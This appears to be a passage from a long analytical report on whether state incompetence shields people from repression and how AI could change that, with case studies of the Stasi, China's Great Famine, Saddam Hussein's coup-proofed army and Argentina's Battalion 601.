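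Schneier thinks this changes the nature of spying as well as its price. A government that keeps every conversation can search past ones without knowing in advance whom it is looking for. *AI and Spying*, his 2025 law journal version of the argument, gives the examples of finding everyone who plans to attend a protest and uncovering an organization by looking for a person who gives similar instructions to several others. He admits that the software misses things and makes mistakes, but so do people, and software can be copied millions of times.

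Department 26 fits this account well. By the mid-1980s its equipment automatically logged the time of each call, the number dialed and, if someone answered, the subscriber's name and address, but a person still had to listen to understand what was said. The Stasi also erased its tapes after a short time, so an officer who became suspicious of someone in May could not go back to what that person had said in February unless a colleague had thought it worth typing up.

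East Germany was also bad at installing telephones, which kept much of the population out of reach of the secret police's wiretaps. By the end of the 1980s, 1.3 million applications for a line were waiting, many of them for ten years or more, and some exchanges used equipment from the 1920s. Jedlitschka says that ordinary citizens had no telephones, so the taps caught only international calls, diplomats, journalists and hotel guests. That is hard to reconcile with 444,000 calls in nine months in a provincial district, but most homes probably did lack a line. A language model could not have fixed the shortage of telephones, although today people buy and carry devices with microphones.

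### What the leaders were told

The Stasi's reports from 1989 suggest that it did not miss important facts for lack of people to open letters and listen to recordings, so the labor shortage does not seem to explain the failure of that year. On June 1 the headquarters evaluation unit sent out a report on opposition groups that named leading members, including the pastor Rainer Eppelmann and the artist Bärbel Bohley. On September 9 it reported on why people wanted to leave the country. On September 29 it reported on Democratic Awakening, a new opposition movement, before the October founding date that Gieseke gives. The informant Schnur became the movement's chairman.

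Popplewell argues that the problem was how the Stasi interpreted such facts. He finds that it gave the Party leadership a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the leaders to resist reform. Unlike an official who reports a good harvest for fear of being punished for a bad one, the Stasi's analysts mostly seem to have believed what they wrote. They interpreted discontent with the same ideological bias as the people they were writing for.

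The reports support him. The analysts could not write that people wanted to "emigrate" to West Germany, because they did not regard it as a legitimate state. On September 19 they proposed a working group of security officials, civil servants and academics to supply arguments for a counteroffensive against the opposition. On October 8, as demonstrations spread, they passed on complaints from loyal citizens that the Party was failing to confront its opponents in debate. Popplewell concludes that even during the revolution the Stasi thought presenting Party policy more vigorously would calm people down.

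In his volume of the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Walter Süß describes a similar belief in the Stasi's ideology, that outside influences were mainly responsible for unrest in East Germany. By the 1980s, however, the Party was struggling to keep its side of an unwritten bargain, under which people stayed obedient in return for a rising standard of living, and it borrowed from the West to do so. Many Stasi officers understood that they could not control the political consequences while the causes remained, and some tried to deal with those causes.

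Information also disappeared on its way up. A former officer of the evaluation unit, quoted by Popplewell, recalled that reports began with the broadest sections of the population, but after the district offices had condensed them, headquarters no longer received "the original information". Kowalczuk and Polzin describe a similar process for tapped calls, which were recorded, transcribed verbatim and then condensed in several stages. Ideology could influence each stage, since a clerk cutting ten pages to one keeps what he thinks his superiors consider important.

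Jedlitschka also rejects the idea that the Stasi was overwhelmed by its own files. He maintains that its system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well to the end, and that the aged Party leaders were paralyzed. They did not react to reports in time and set the Stasi no clear goals, so its officers lost direction too. Former officers give much the same account, and one insisted that the Stasi had reported shortages for years. The officers had a motive to say this, because many of them felt in 1990 that the Party had betrayed them and was leaving them to take the blame.

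These two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a filing system can get a report to the right desk promptly even if the report is wrong about its subject. The evidence is stronger for distortion than for overload, since the surviving reports contain the names and grievances that mattered, along with remedies that had no chance of working. It is much harder to say how much difference better reports would have made to leaders who were slow to act on the ones they had. The record is also thinnest for the period that matters most, because in the winter of 1989–90 the Stasi destroyed or removed about a quarter of its files, especially those on its latest cases. The missing files may have contained warnings that nobody passed on.

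Even with more information, the government would still have had to decide whether to shoot protesters. The Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and on June 10 the Stasi issued an order about the events in China. An order that reached its Leipzig office on October 16 told officers that appeals to the crowd would come first, so that no one could claim they hadn't been warned if violence followed. The government still had its police, its army and the Stasi, but it fell without a gunshot, as Jedlitschka puts it. Egon Krenz, who replaced Erich Honecker as Party leader that month, later said that he had never wanted to use force, though he had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

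Honecker had thought differently in 1980, when he told the Polish ambassador that force had proved effective in the crises of 1953, 1956 and 1968. Süß argues that by 1989, changes abroad, in society and within the security apparatus had ruled out a violent solution. That fall, even Mielke favored compromises he had condemned as capitulation when Polish leaders considered them eight years earlier. The leaders had the means to do much more harm than they did, so something other than incompetence restrained them.

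### What cheap listening would have changed

AI would have made the greatest difference to people whom the Stasi was not already watching. In Erfurt, the Stasi left 29 of every 30 letters unopened, and in Leipzig more than 230,000 of the calls it tapped in nine months were never transcribed. Some of the people it missed criticized the government or planned to leave the country, and they came to less harm because of the Stasi's incompetence or, more exactly, its lack of money and staff. With software to read every letter and transcribe every call, the Stasi could have found people who wanted to leave before they applied, and recorded which friends they had told.

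The protection was weaker than these numbers suggest, because East Germans could not know which letters the Stasi opened. Jedlitschka considers the myth of an all-seeing Stasi crucial to its power, since fear kept most people obedient. Many people were careful on the telephone even when nobody was listening to their calls. AI would make the myth closer to true, which would matter most to people who had not believed it.

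Machine transcription would have done less against the organized opposition. The Stasi already had the leaders' names, and an informant attended their secret meetings. Transcripts might have added the names of several thousand sympathizers. But by October the government's problem was that it could not decide what to do about the large crowds gathering openly in the streets.

Distortion is a harder test for Schneier's argument, because whether AI could have fixed it depends on where it arose. If district offices removed the meaning from local reports, AI offers a remedy. Mielke could have had a model summarize every county report directly, or asked it what people in Leipzig complained about most and read 50 of the original complaints. He would not have needed the chain of clerks, who had chances to leave out bad news.

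That remedy works only if the leader wants to know the truth. If Popplewell is right that the people at the top shared the same beliefs, removing the middle layers would not have removed the distortion. Somebody has to tell the software what to look for, and a Stasi officer would probably have asked it to identify the Western influences behind each protest. It could usually have found a few, because dissidents did telephone supporters in West Berlin. The software would then have repeated the analysts' mistake at greater length and with more documentation. A model less bound by the officer's question might have reported that people were angry about travel restrictions and empty shops, but the leaders had been hearing about the shops for years.

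This also makes it harder to say whether incompetence reduced harm. The shortage of listeners spared individual people every day, but the distorted reports did not help them. The reports may have prolonged the repression by encouraging the Party to refuse reform. They may also have helped to end it, because leaders who had understood the country earlier could have offered concessions when these might still have kept them in power. An AI system that gave a dictator accurate reports could therefore make his rule both milder and longer.

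## China's famine of 1959–1961 and incompetence as a cause of harm

False reports misled China's leaders about how much grain there was, much as distorted reports misled East Germany's leaders about how people felt thirty years later. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine. Most historians do not think the government set out to starve the peasants, who were its main supporters. The famine is therefore the main case against treating government incompetence as a protection.

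In 1981, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated that the famine killed 16.5 million people. Judith Banister estimated 30 million in 1987, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million in 2010. The estimates differ because nobody counted the dead reliably, and the government later played down the numbers. Researchers have to estimate how many more people died than in normal years, so their results depend on how many deaths they assume the official registers missed and which death rate they treat as normal. Dikötter also used local reports from Communist Party archives.

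### From a harvest target to hunger

The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958–1961 to industrialize China at high speed. The government blamed bad weather and local officials who had exaggerated their harvests. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe a longer chain of causes:

1. At the start of the year the central government set production targets and a grain quota for each province. Provinces divided their quotas among prefectures, which divided them among counties.
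2. Planners worked out the quotas from past harvests. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so their figures were usually at least two years old.
3. Local officials falsified the figures in both directions. Many reported too little, to keep grain for their villages or themselves. Others reported too much, because they were under pressure to meet a target or wanted promotion.
4. After the autumn harvest, villages handed over their quotas even if they had too little left to eat. The state had banned private grain stores and private trade, and it stopped peasants from moving elsewhere.
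5. In 1959 grain production per person fell by 15%, yet the government took a larger share of the harvest than in 1958. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, warned of famine at a meeting of Party leaders in July 1959. Other leaders replied that if there was a shortage, it came from weak enforcement of the collective system. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of supposed "right opportunists", which made it dangerous for anyone lower down to report hunger. An earlier purge had sent many statisticians away for re-education. About seven men on the Party's Standing Committee made almost all decisions about grain, and Mao had cut their meetings from two a week to six a year.

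The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. It then encouraged peasants to punish local leaders for the famine, so officials who had kept quiet about hunger to avoid an earlier purge could still be purged.

### A fixed quota applied to a false harvest

A small example shows how a moderate fall in the harvest can starve people. Meng and colleagues estimate that the average villager needed about 1,871 calories a day, or roughly 190 kg of grain a year, for hard work and healthy growth, and at most 804 calories a day, or roughly 82 kg a year, to stay alive. Suppose two communes have 10,000 people each, and the state takes everything it expects each to grow beyond 1,900 tons.

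| | Commune with better land | Commune with poorer land |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 3,000 tons | 2,000 tons |
| Quota | 1,100 tons | 100 tons |
| Harvest after a 15% fall | 2,550 tons | 1,700 tons |
| Grain left per person | 145 kg | 160 kg |
| Quota if officials had overstated the normal harvest by 30% | 2,000 tons | 700 tons |
| Grain left per person | 55 kg | 100 kg |

Even with honest reports, the people on the better land end up hungrier, because their harvest falls by more tons and the quota does not change. Exaggerated reports then push them well below the survival level, although they grew 255 kg of grain each. If the state had measured the harvest before collecting, it could have taken 650 tons from the better commune, sent 200 of them to the poorer one and left everyone in both with 190 kg. The cities would have received 450 tons instead of the 1,200 they expected.

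### What the provincial data show

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 19 provinces that accounted for about 87% of the famine deaths. After the state's collections in 1959, the countryside as a whole still had enough grain for 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. So the deaths must have come from unequal distribution of food among rural areas. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, but only during the famine.

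Official harvest figures from the famine years are suspect, so "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" estimates production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. As a check, it counts the people born in those years who were still alive in the 1990 census, since a severe famine leaves few of them. Counties with good conditions for growing grain had fewer such survivors.

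They then calculated how far each harvest fell short of what planners would have expected:

Expected harvest = harvest two years earlier × (1 + average recent growth rate)²

Death rates rose with the shortfall. With no shortfall, the model predicts about 10.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine. Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of famine deaths to the inflexible quotas, depending on what else they control for. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on their reconstruction of what planners expected. The estimate also includes deaths caused by slow relief, which they could not separate from deaths caused by taking too much grain.

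The quotas were rigid partly for a good reason, since a village could not lower a fixed quota by lying about that year's harvest. But this rigidity also meant that the system ignored honest reports.

Another explanation is ambition. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Alternate members took about 3% more excess grain, and their provinces had about 1.1 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. Political rank alone seemed to explain almost 17% of the excess death rate.

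Those numbers are no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review published an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already retested the idea by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in grain collection between these leaders was three times the average difference between full and alternate members. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been near the line. Ambition probably made some officials take more grain, but how many deaths this caused is unknown. Meng and colleagues found that political zeal, measured in other ways, explained much less of the variation in death rates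 than productivity did.

China's government was good at taking grain but bad at knowing how much there was. People survived by eating unripe crops in the fields or hiding grain, and they had a better chance where officials failed to stop them. A state equally ignorant but worse at collecting grain would have killed fewer people. The famine is strong evidence that a government can do great harm when some of its abilities far exceed others, but weaker evidence that incompetence in general is dangerous.

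### Do more capable states abuse people less?

One famine cannot show whether incompetence protects people on average. *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights* (Englehart 2009) compared countries worldwide over time, using low tax revenue, corruption and a lack of law and order as signs of a weak state. Weak states usually had worse records on personal security, because their police could not stop private violence and their agents abused people without orders. Extrajudicial killings depended heavily on how capable the state was, while political imprisonment depended more on whether the state was democratic. In a later book, Englehart argues that even strong authoritarian states tend to have better human rights conditions than weak ones.

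*Managing to mitigate abuse*, a study of 134 countries from 1984 to 2010, supports the general finding. It combines several indicators into one score for bureaucratic capacity and reports that people were safer from bodily abuse where the score was higher, independently of how democratic the country was.

Chae (2021), in *Are stronger states more humane?*, objects that these averages mix two kinds of abuse. A capable government can prevent unauthorized abuse, such as a policeman beating a suspect to extort money, but greater capacity need not reduce authorized abuse, such as a policeman beating a dissident on the president's orders. In data on 142 countries from 1981 to 2002, capacity improved human rights in democracies but not necessarily in autocracies. Corruption can also protect the victims of authorized abuse, as when loosely supervised detectives in Utrecht took money to let Jews go.

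Chae's distinction fits the evidence better than a single rule for all states, but the correlations are hard to interpret. Civil war makes governments both weaker and more violent, so weakness may be partly a result of the violence. Some measures of capacity also come close to measuring good conduct. A country whose police obey the law scores well on law and order, and that obedience also reduces abuse. Researchers usually base their abuse scores on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which can miss what a competent secret police hides. Police may also have little reason to use violence against a frightened population.

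The studies are also a poor guide to disasters like China's. Their scores for torture, killing and imprisonment do not count people who starve because of a grain quota, and the data begin two decades after the famine. The famine deaths fit neither of Chae's categories, because they were the unintended result of a policy that officials were ordered to carry out. The studies are a poor guide to AI too, because AI could give a ruler much better surveillance without making the courts honest or the police law-abiding.

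### Would AI have corrected the reports?

A satellite can photograph every field in a province, and software can estimate the grain harvest from the images. This requires no reports from village officials, and the estimate could be ready before the state collects its quota. If inflexible quotas caused 32–43% of the famine's deaths, as Meng and colleagues calculate, then timely figures in 1959, had the government acted on them, might have saved roughly 5 million to 19 million people, depending on the death toll one accepts.

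The best evidence that machines can get around dishonest officials comes from air pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues) compares pollution readings from just before and just after China automated its monitoring stations, city by city. Reported levels of PM10, tiny particles that people can inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. Under-reporting had been worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. The American Economic Association, summarizing the study, notes that reported pollution increased in more than 70% of the cities, which suggests that manipulation was widespread.

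Officials can also tamper with what a sensor measures. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes concerns that local governments sprayed water near air-monitoring stations to make the air seem cleaner. The central government handed maintenance of the stations to private firms, but cities can pressure those firms too.

Grain would be harder to measure than dust. To estimate a harvest from a picture of a field, software needs examples of fields where someone weighed the harvest. If officials exaggerated those weights, the estimates would be too high as well. Independent inspectors could weigh the harvest from a sample of fields, but someone would have to protect them from the next purge. Accurate estimates could also do harm by revealing how much grain a village had hidden.

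The political scientist Margaret Roberts told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI might make a government less dependent on human agents whose incentives differ from its own. But Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, which limits this advantage. An AI system trained on such data has few examples of what people say when they are not afraid.

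Eddie Yang tested this idea in a censorship experiment described in Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly. That remedy has limits, because political discussion on Western platforms often differs in language and style from discussion inside China (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

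The experiment is more relevant to measuring opinions than to measuring harvests. Censorship would not distort satellite images of wheat, but it would affect a system that reads villagers' messages for signs of hunger, because people who have seen a neighbor punished for complaining will write about something else. Newer language models may be less affected than Yang's classifier because they learn from text from all over the world. Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese political communication, told Truex that Chinese models do well on most tasks unrelated to politics. But she also described how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted a conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao came up. A model with that rule would be poorly suited to advising on a famine that Mao's policies had caused.

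Another objection, made by Farrell, Newman and Wallace in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), is that a leader's ideology shapes what the software looks for and how officials interpret the results, so the system repeats the leader's prejudices back to him. Democracies make such mistakes too, but voters, journalists and opposition parties can point them out. In an autocracy the error can grow, because each decision produces new data that seem to confirm it. For example, if Mao had used software to look for grain hidden by peasants, it might have treated every unmet quota as a sign of theft. Searches would then have left those villages with even less food, and the villages would have missed the next quota too.

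China's response to Covid-19 supports part of this argument. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government built an online system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues recount that officials in Wuhan did not use it in late 2019, punished a doctor who warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. But the system relied on local officials to enter the cases, so its failure is weaker evidence about software that could read hospital records directly. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims". Another of its examples, the faulty intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, involved no known AI error.

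Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that automation can make bad data look authoritative. Mao might have doubted a county secretary who claimed an impossible harvest, but he might have trusted the same number on a computer-generated map.

AI could therefore have sped up the counting of harvests much more easily than it could have overcome the leaders' refusal to believe bad news. Peng had warned them three months before the autumn collection. A satellite estimate would have been harder to dismiss as disloyalty than his warning was, and it might have persuaded some of his colleagues, but somebody would still have had to present it to Mao.

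The government eventually made its quotas safer without better information, by taking less grain. Its share of the harvest fell to about 10% by 1965 and stayed between 6% and 19% for the next twenty years. Production per person fell by 5–10% several times after the famine without causing another, because villages had grain to spare. Accurate forecasts could tempt a government to give up that margin and collect nearly the whole surplus, which would leave villages with little to eat if a forecast was wrong.

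## Saddam Hussein's army and whether AI ends the choice between loyalty and competence

Mao Zedong wanted a capable government but damaged it by punishing officials who told the truth. Saddam Hussein, who led Iraq from 1979 to 2003, weakened his own army on purpose, because a capable army might have overthrown him. According to one of his generals, Saddam said that the army was "like a pet tiger". Iraqi officers had staged seven coups between 1936 and 1941, and they staged or supported more in 1958, 1963 and 1968. The 1968 coup brought Saddam's Ba'th Party to power.

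Political scientists call such precautions coup-proofing: arranging an army or police force so that it cannot seize power, which usually makes it less effective. In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) traced this effect in Iraq using captured documents and tapes of Saddam's meetings. Late in his war with Iran, Saddam relaxed the precautions for some units and kept them for others, so researchers can compare Iraqi soldiers who fought the same enemy under different rules.

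### How Saddam protected himself from his officers

During the 1970s, membership of the Ba'th Party became the main qualification for promotion. Saddam gave senior posts to relatives and others from his hometown of Tikrit. He promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and put them in charge of divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. In 1980 a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed promotion only because he was not in the party. Saddam approved the promotion, but only after a long discussion of whether the officer was trustworthy.

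Training also suffered. Iraq bought advanced Soviet weapons but sent few officers abroad to learn how to use them, because Saddam feared they would come back with communist ideas. The Popular Army, a party militia he built up to counterbalance the regular army, had 250,000 members in 1980. Most received about two months of instruction, mainly with small arms.

Saddam also kept the Popular Army and the Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the palace, outside the normal chain of command, and each answered to him. Plotters would have had to recruit several forces or fight their way into the capital. He moved officers often so that they could not win a personal following, and commanders at the front were afraid to act without permission.

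Finally, he spied on his own side. Political officers in the units reported to him, and intelligence officers listened to commanders' conversations. Officers avoided talking to one another in case it looked like plotting. Because admitting failure could mean execution, they hid their losses and therefore did not get reinforcements. Some later said they learned what was happening at the front sooner from news reports than from their own commanders.

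### What the precautions cost in 1980

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. The Iraqi government said it was responding to 69 Iranian violations of its airspace since April and to shelling from disputed border land, but it had been preparing the invasion for some time. Saddam also feared that Iran's new revolutionary government would stir up Iraq's Shia majority, and Iranian propaganda was calling for his removal.

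The odds favored Iraq. Iran had purged its officers after the 1979 revolution, and most of its combat units were at only 30–50% of full strength. Iraq had about 2,750 tanks to Iran's 500 working ones, and in some places its troops outnumbered the defenders by six to one. Yet Iraq's opening air strikes, which imitated Israel's in 1967, did almost no damage, and its armored divisions advanced slowly and let retreating Iranians escape.

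At Khorramshahr, a city of 70,000, some 3,000 regular soldiers and thousands of Revolutionary Guards held out for about four weeks with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. The Iraqi troops had no training in urban combat, so their commanders had to rush two brigades through an improvised course before they could take the city. Iraq suffered about 8,000 casualties in the battle. In December Saddam announced that he would only defend the territory he held. By the middle of 1982 Iran had recovered most of it.

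Coup-proofing therefore protected most of the Iranians whom Iraq might otherwise have conquered, but it did much less for the people who had to fight. Iran's clerical leaders distrusted the officers inherited from the Shah and coup-proofed their army in much the same way, so neither side could win. The war lasted almost eight years and killed at least 200,000 Iranian soldiers and 105,000 Iraqis. Talmadge believes that far fewer people would have died if the war had ended sooner.

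The army's lack of skill also encouraged Iraq to use cruder methods. Iraq began using chemical weapons in 1983 and firing large numbers of missiles at Iranian cities in 1985. When Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf, in February 1986, Iraqi counterattacks failed and only gas stabilized the front. But incompetence doesn't fully explain the use of gas, because Iraq kept using it after its army improved.

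### The Republican Guard after 1986

Iraq lost another battle, at Mehran, later in 1986. Saddam had made small changes since the defeats of 1982, such as promoting some officers who had fought well, but now he went much further. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, connects the reform to Saddam beginning to see Iran as a greater threat than his own officers.

Saddam reformed only part of the army, mainly the Republican Guard. He removed incompetent friends and relatives from their posts and searched the other units for their best officers. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen by the end. Its soldiers left the front to retrain, practicing attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and its firing ranges ran day and night. Saddam also withdrew many of the political officers, stopped moving commanders around, and let them make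 decisions in the field and talk directly to the air force and neighboring units.

The results appeared slowly. In early 1987 Guard units held their ground better than the regular army when Iran attacked the city of Basra, but their counterattacks still failed because tanks and infantry did not work together. A year later Iraq went back on the offensive.

| | Invasion of Iran, 1980 | Recapture of Faw, April 1988 |
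|---|---|---|
| Iraqi force | Five divisions in the main southern attack | About 100,000 soldiers, mostly Republican Guard |
| Iranian force | Two weak divisions and two weak brigades in the south | 8,000–15,000 soldiers |
| Coordination | Poor between tanks, infantry and aircraft | Troops landing on the coast joined up with a division attacking from the north |
| Result | Iraq took one major city, then stalled | Iraq retook the peninsula in 35 hours |
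| Iraqi losses | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |

Iraq won four more battles by mid-July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

Other factors besides better practices helped Iraq. At Faw the Iraqis had several times as many men as the Iranians, and they used nerve gas liberally. Iran was running short of volunteers after years of sending lightly armed men straight at Iraqi guns. Gulf states had also supported Iraq, and the United States had supplied it with intelligence. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack, whom Talmadge cites, calls the Iraqi improvement modest and says the troops were following a detailed script.

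Talmadge replies that Iraq had owned more and better weapons than Iran for six years without being able to use them well, and that most foreign military aid arrived between 1981 and 1983. American officials complained in February 1986 that the Iraqis were "unable or unwilling" to act on the intelligence. The invasion of 1980 also supports her case, since Iraq had surprise and superior numbers then too. Numbers and gas probably explain much of the speed of Iran's collapse, but not how Iraqi units learned to land troops on a coast and meet another force coming from the opposite direction. In a second example, South Vietnam's leaders exempted one division from similar precautions, and it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese while the rest of the army did badly.

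None of this required new technology. Saddam could have trained his infantry in 1980 for the price of instructors and ammunition, but he was afraid to. He was still afraid while reforming the Guard, so he created a separate Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad. After the war, he removed many of the commanders who had won it.

An AI system that assessed Saddam's army in 1980 would probably have recommended more training, which his generals were still begging for in March 1987. It might also have identified the weak units sooner. But Saddam had good intelligence from American satellites and could make little use of it, because the officers who received it could not act quickly. To improve this army, AI would have had to make Saddam less afraid of competent officers.

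### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre official

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why dictators fear able subordinates. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls their model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article for general readers, one of the two describes it as a "toy model", useful for seeing roughly how something works but not for making exact forecasts.

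In the model, able and mediocre officials are equally selfish but differ in judgment. A vizier, or chief minister, can stay loyal or help an enemy who wants to overthrow the ruler. An able vizier is better at telling which enemies will win, so he stays loyal when the ruler is safe and changes sides when the ruler most needs him. A mediocre one cannot tell, and backing the wrong enemy means death, so he does better to stay loyal.

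Rewards and threats only partly solve the problem. The vizier has to trust the ruler to deliver a promised reward later, and the ruler cannot carry out a threat of execution if the plot succeeds.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Egorov and Sonin. Suppose that no plot can succeed without the head of security, and that one plot in five is strong enough to succeed with his help. Keeping his job is worth 1 to him, a successful plot is worth 3, and a failed one is worth 0. Staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler.

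| | Mediocre head of security | Able head of security |
|---|---|---|
| Value to him of joining a plot | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, whichever plot it is | 3 if it is strong, 0 if it is weak |
| What he does | Stays loyal, since 0.6 is less than 1 | Joins the strong plots |
| Extra value of his work to the ruler | 0 | 5 a year |
| Ruler's expected loss, with a 10% chance of a plot each year | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 |
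| Ruler's expected loss, with a 50% chance of a plot each year | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 |

Suppose a ruler gains 5 by hiring an able man. A secure ruler who risks 2 by doing so will hire him, but an insecure ruler who risks 10 will choose a mediocre man instead. If a foreign army invades and raises the value of good work to 15, even the insecure ruler will choose the able man. Saddam made roughly that switch after 1986 and reversed it when peace came. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge finds a similar pattern more generally. Regimes facing serious coup threats tend to waste their military strength, while those with fewer internal worries and ambitious foreign goals tend to adopt practices that work.

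Whether rulers must choose between loyalty and competence is less settled than the example suggests. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Scharpf and Gläßel, 2019) describes two other theories. Zakharov expects able officials to stand by while the ruler falls, because any successor will need them. McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers always do better with skilled guards, provided they limit the resources those guards control. Researchers have not tested these theories systematically, because it is very hard to measure a minister's judgment or his chances in a coup.

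### Who joined Argentina's secret police

A ruler who is content with mediocre agents still has to find people willing to do the work. The military officers who ruled Argentina until 1983 said they were fighting subversion. Their army's Intelligence Battalion 601 directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people. To find out who joined the battalion, Scharpf and Gläßel compared its agents with the rest of the 4,287 army officers who served between 1975 and 1983.

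Their explanation starts with the fact that an army has many junior posts and few senior ones. Cadets who do well at the military academy get the further training that leads to high rank. Those who do badly get stuck, and the army may force them to retire if it repeatedly passes them over for promotion. Secret police work offers them another way up. Successful officers avoid it because it is unpleasant and carries a stigma, so weaker officers face less competition there and can impress their superiors with zeal rather than ability.

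The data fit this account. Officers who had performed poorly early in their careers, and so risked dismissal, were more likely to join the battalion. Low ability in the regular army therefore did not protect the battalion's victims, because it supplied men willing to pursue them. Worry about their careers is enough to explain why these men joined, without assuming that they were sadists or fanatics.

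However, poor marks at an academy do not show that an officer was bad at secret police work, since a man who failed at planning artillery fire may still have been able to follow a trade unionist home. The study also covers only one army, in a country without the religious or ethnic divisions that guided recruitment in Iraq. Scharpf thinks the same career pressures exist in democracies today and gives American agencies as examples, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). The Argentine data cannot show how strong those pressures are in democracies.

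AI could reduce a ruler's need for such people. If software sorted informants' reports, he would not have to promise anyone a promotion for doing it, or rely on staff who might develop the insomnia and depression that Brazilian secret police officers reported. He would still need people to make the arrests, and he could keep recruiting officers with stalled careers to do that.

### Watching officials more closely

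In a 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers rulers two ways around the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarizes these as monitoring (watching subordinates more closely) and substitution (replacing them with AI). If either worked fully, a dictator could have a capable state without depending on people who might turn on him.

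Software could detect when an official starts spending more or meeting different people. Rulers have always been able to ask informants about such things, but informants have interests of their own.

In the illustration above, imperfect monitoring could be enough. If it stopped half of the able man's betrayals in time, the insecure ruler's expected loss would fall from 10 to 5, and hiring him would no longer leave the ruler worse off. If it stopped more than two-thirds, joining even a strong plot would be worth less than 1 to the able man, so he would stay loyal. False alarms would make his loyalty harder to secure. If loyal officials lost their jobs to wrongful accusations half the time, loyalty would be worth only 0.5, and the software would have to stop more than five in six betrayals.

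China has tried a version of this against corruption. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for those governments to tolerate.

The number of officials flagged suggests that software can find misconduct on a scale that informants would struggle to match, although it does not show how many of those officials were guilty. Embezzlement is also easier to detect than disloyalty, because stolen money usually ends up in a bank account or a house, while a general who has decided not to defend the president next time may leave no record. The rollback shows that monitoring needs the support of powerful people, some of whom have something to hide.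 It is weaker evidence about monitoring meant to prevent coups, because a ruler who feared for his life would probably insist on keeping the system even if local governments disliked it.

Saddam monitored his officers, and they responded by telling him and one another less. Officers who knew that software read every message might become even more guarded. But AI could also lead officers to communicate more. Saddam restricted contact between units partly because he could not be sure of hearing every conversation. If software had monitored them all, he might have felt safe enough to let a tank commander call the air force. Which effect would be stronger depends on whether officers believed that the software could distinguish a battle plan from a conspiracy.

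A government that catches a disloyal official must also deal with him. Scharpf and Gläßel note that monitoring does not change what subordinates want, and that many governments lack the resources to identify and punish those who disobey. AI helps identify them, but someone still has to arrest them, and a government that dismisses 8,700 officials has to replace them. Lian (2026) makes a similar point about repression in general in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, which is that a ruler may see everything his opponents do and still rely on people who can shirk, defect or disobey.

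### Replacing officials

AI could replace some of those men. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist. She was pleased that such anchors need no salary and that the police will never search their homes. An artificial anchor also will not run onto a live news program with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more.

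Gunitsky reports that in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The announcement does not show that the agents can do the work, or that the government wants to get rid of disloyal officials, since any government would like an agent that issues trade licenses overnight. "Half of operations" is also ambiguous. Most of a ministry's cases are routine, and agents can already do much routine office work, so a government could automate half its transactions and still depend on people for its police, its army and nearly every decision that matters to the ruler's survival. It would, however, lose some of the clerks who might have quietly obstructed an order.

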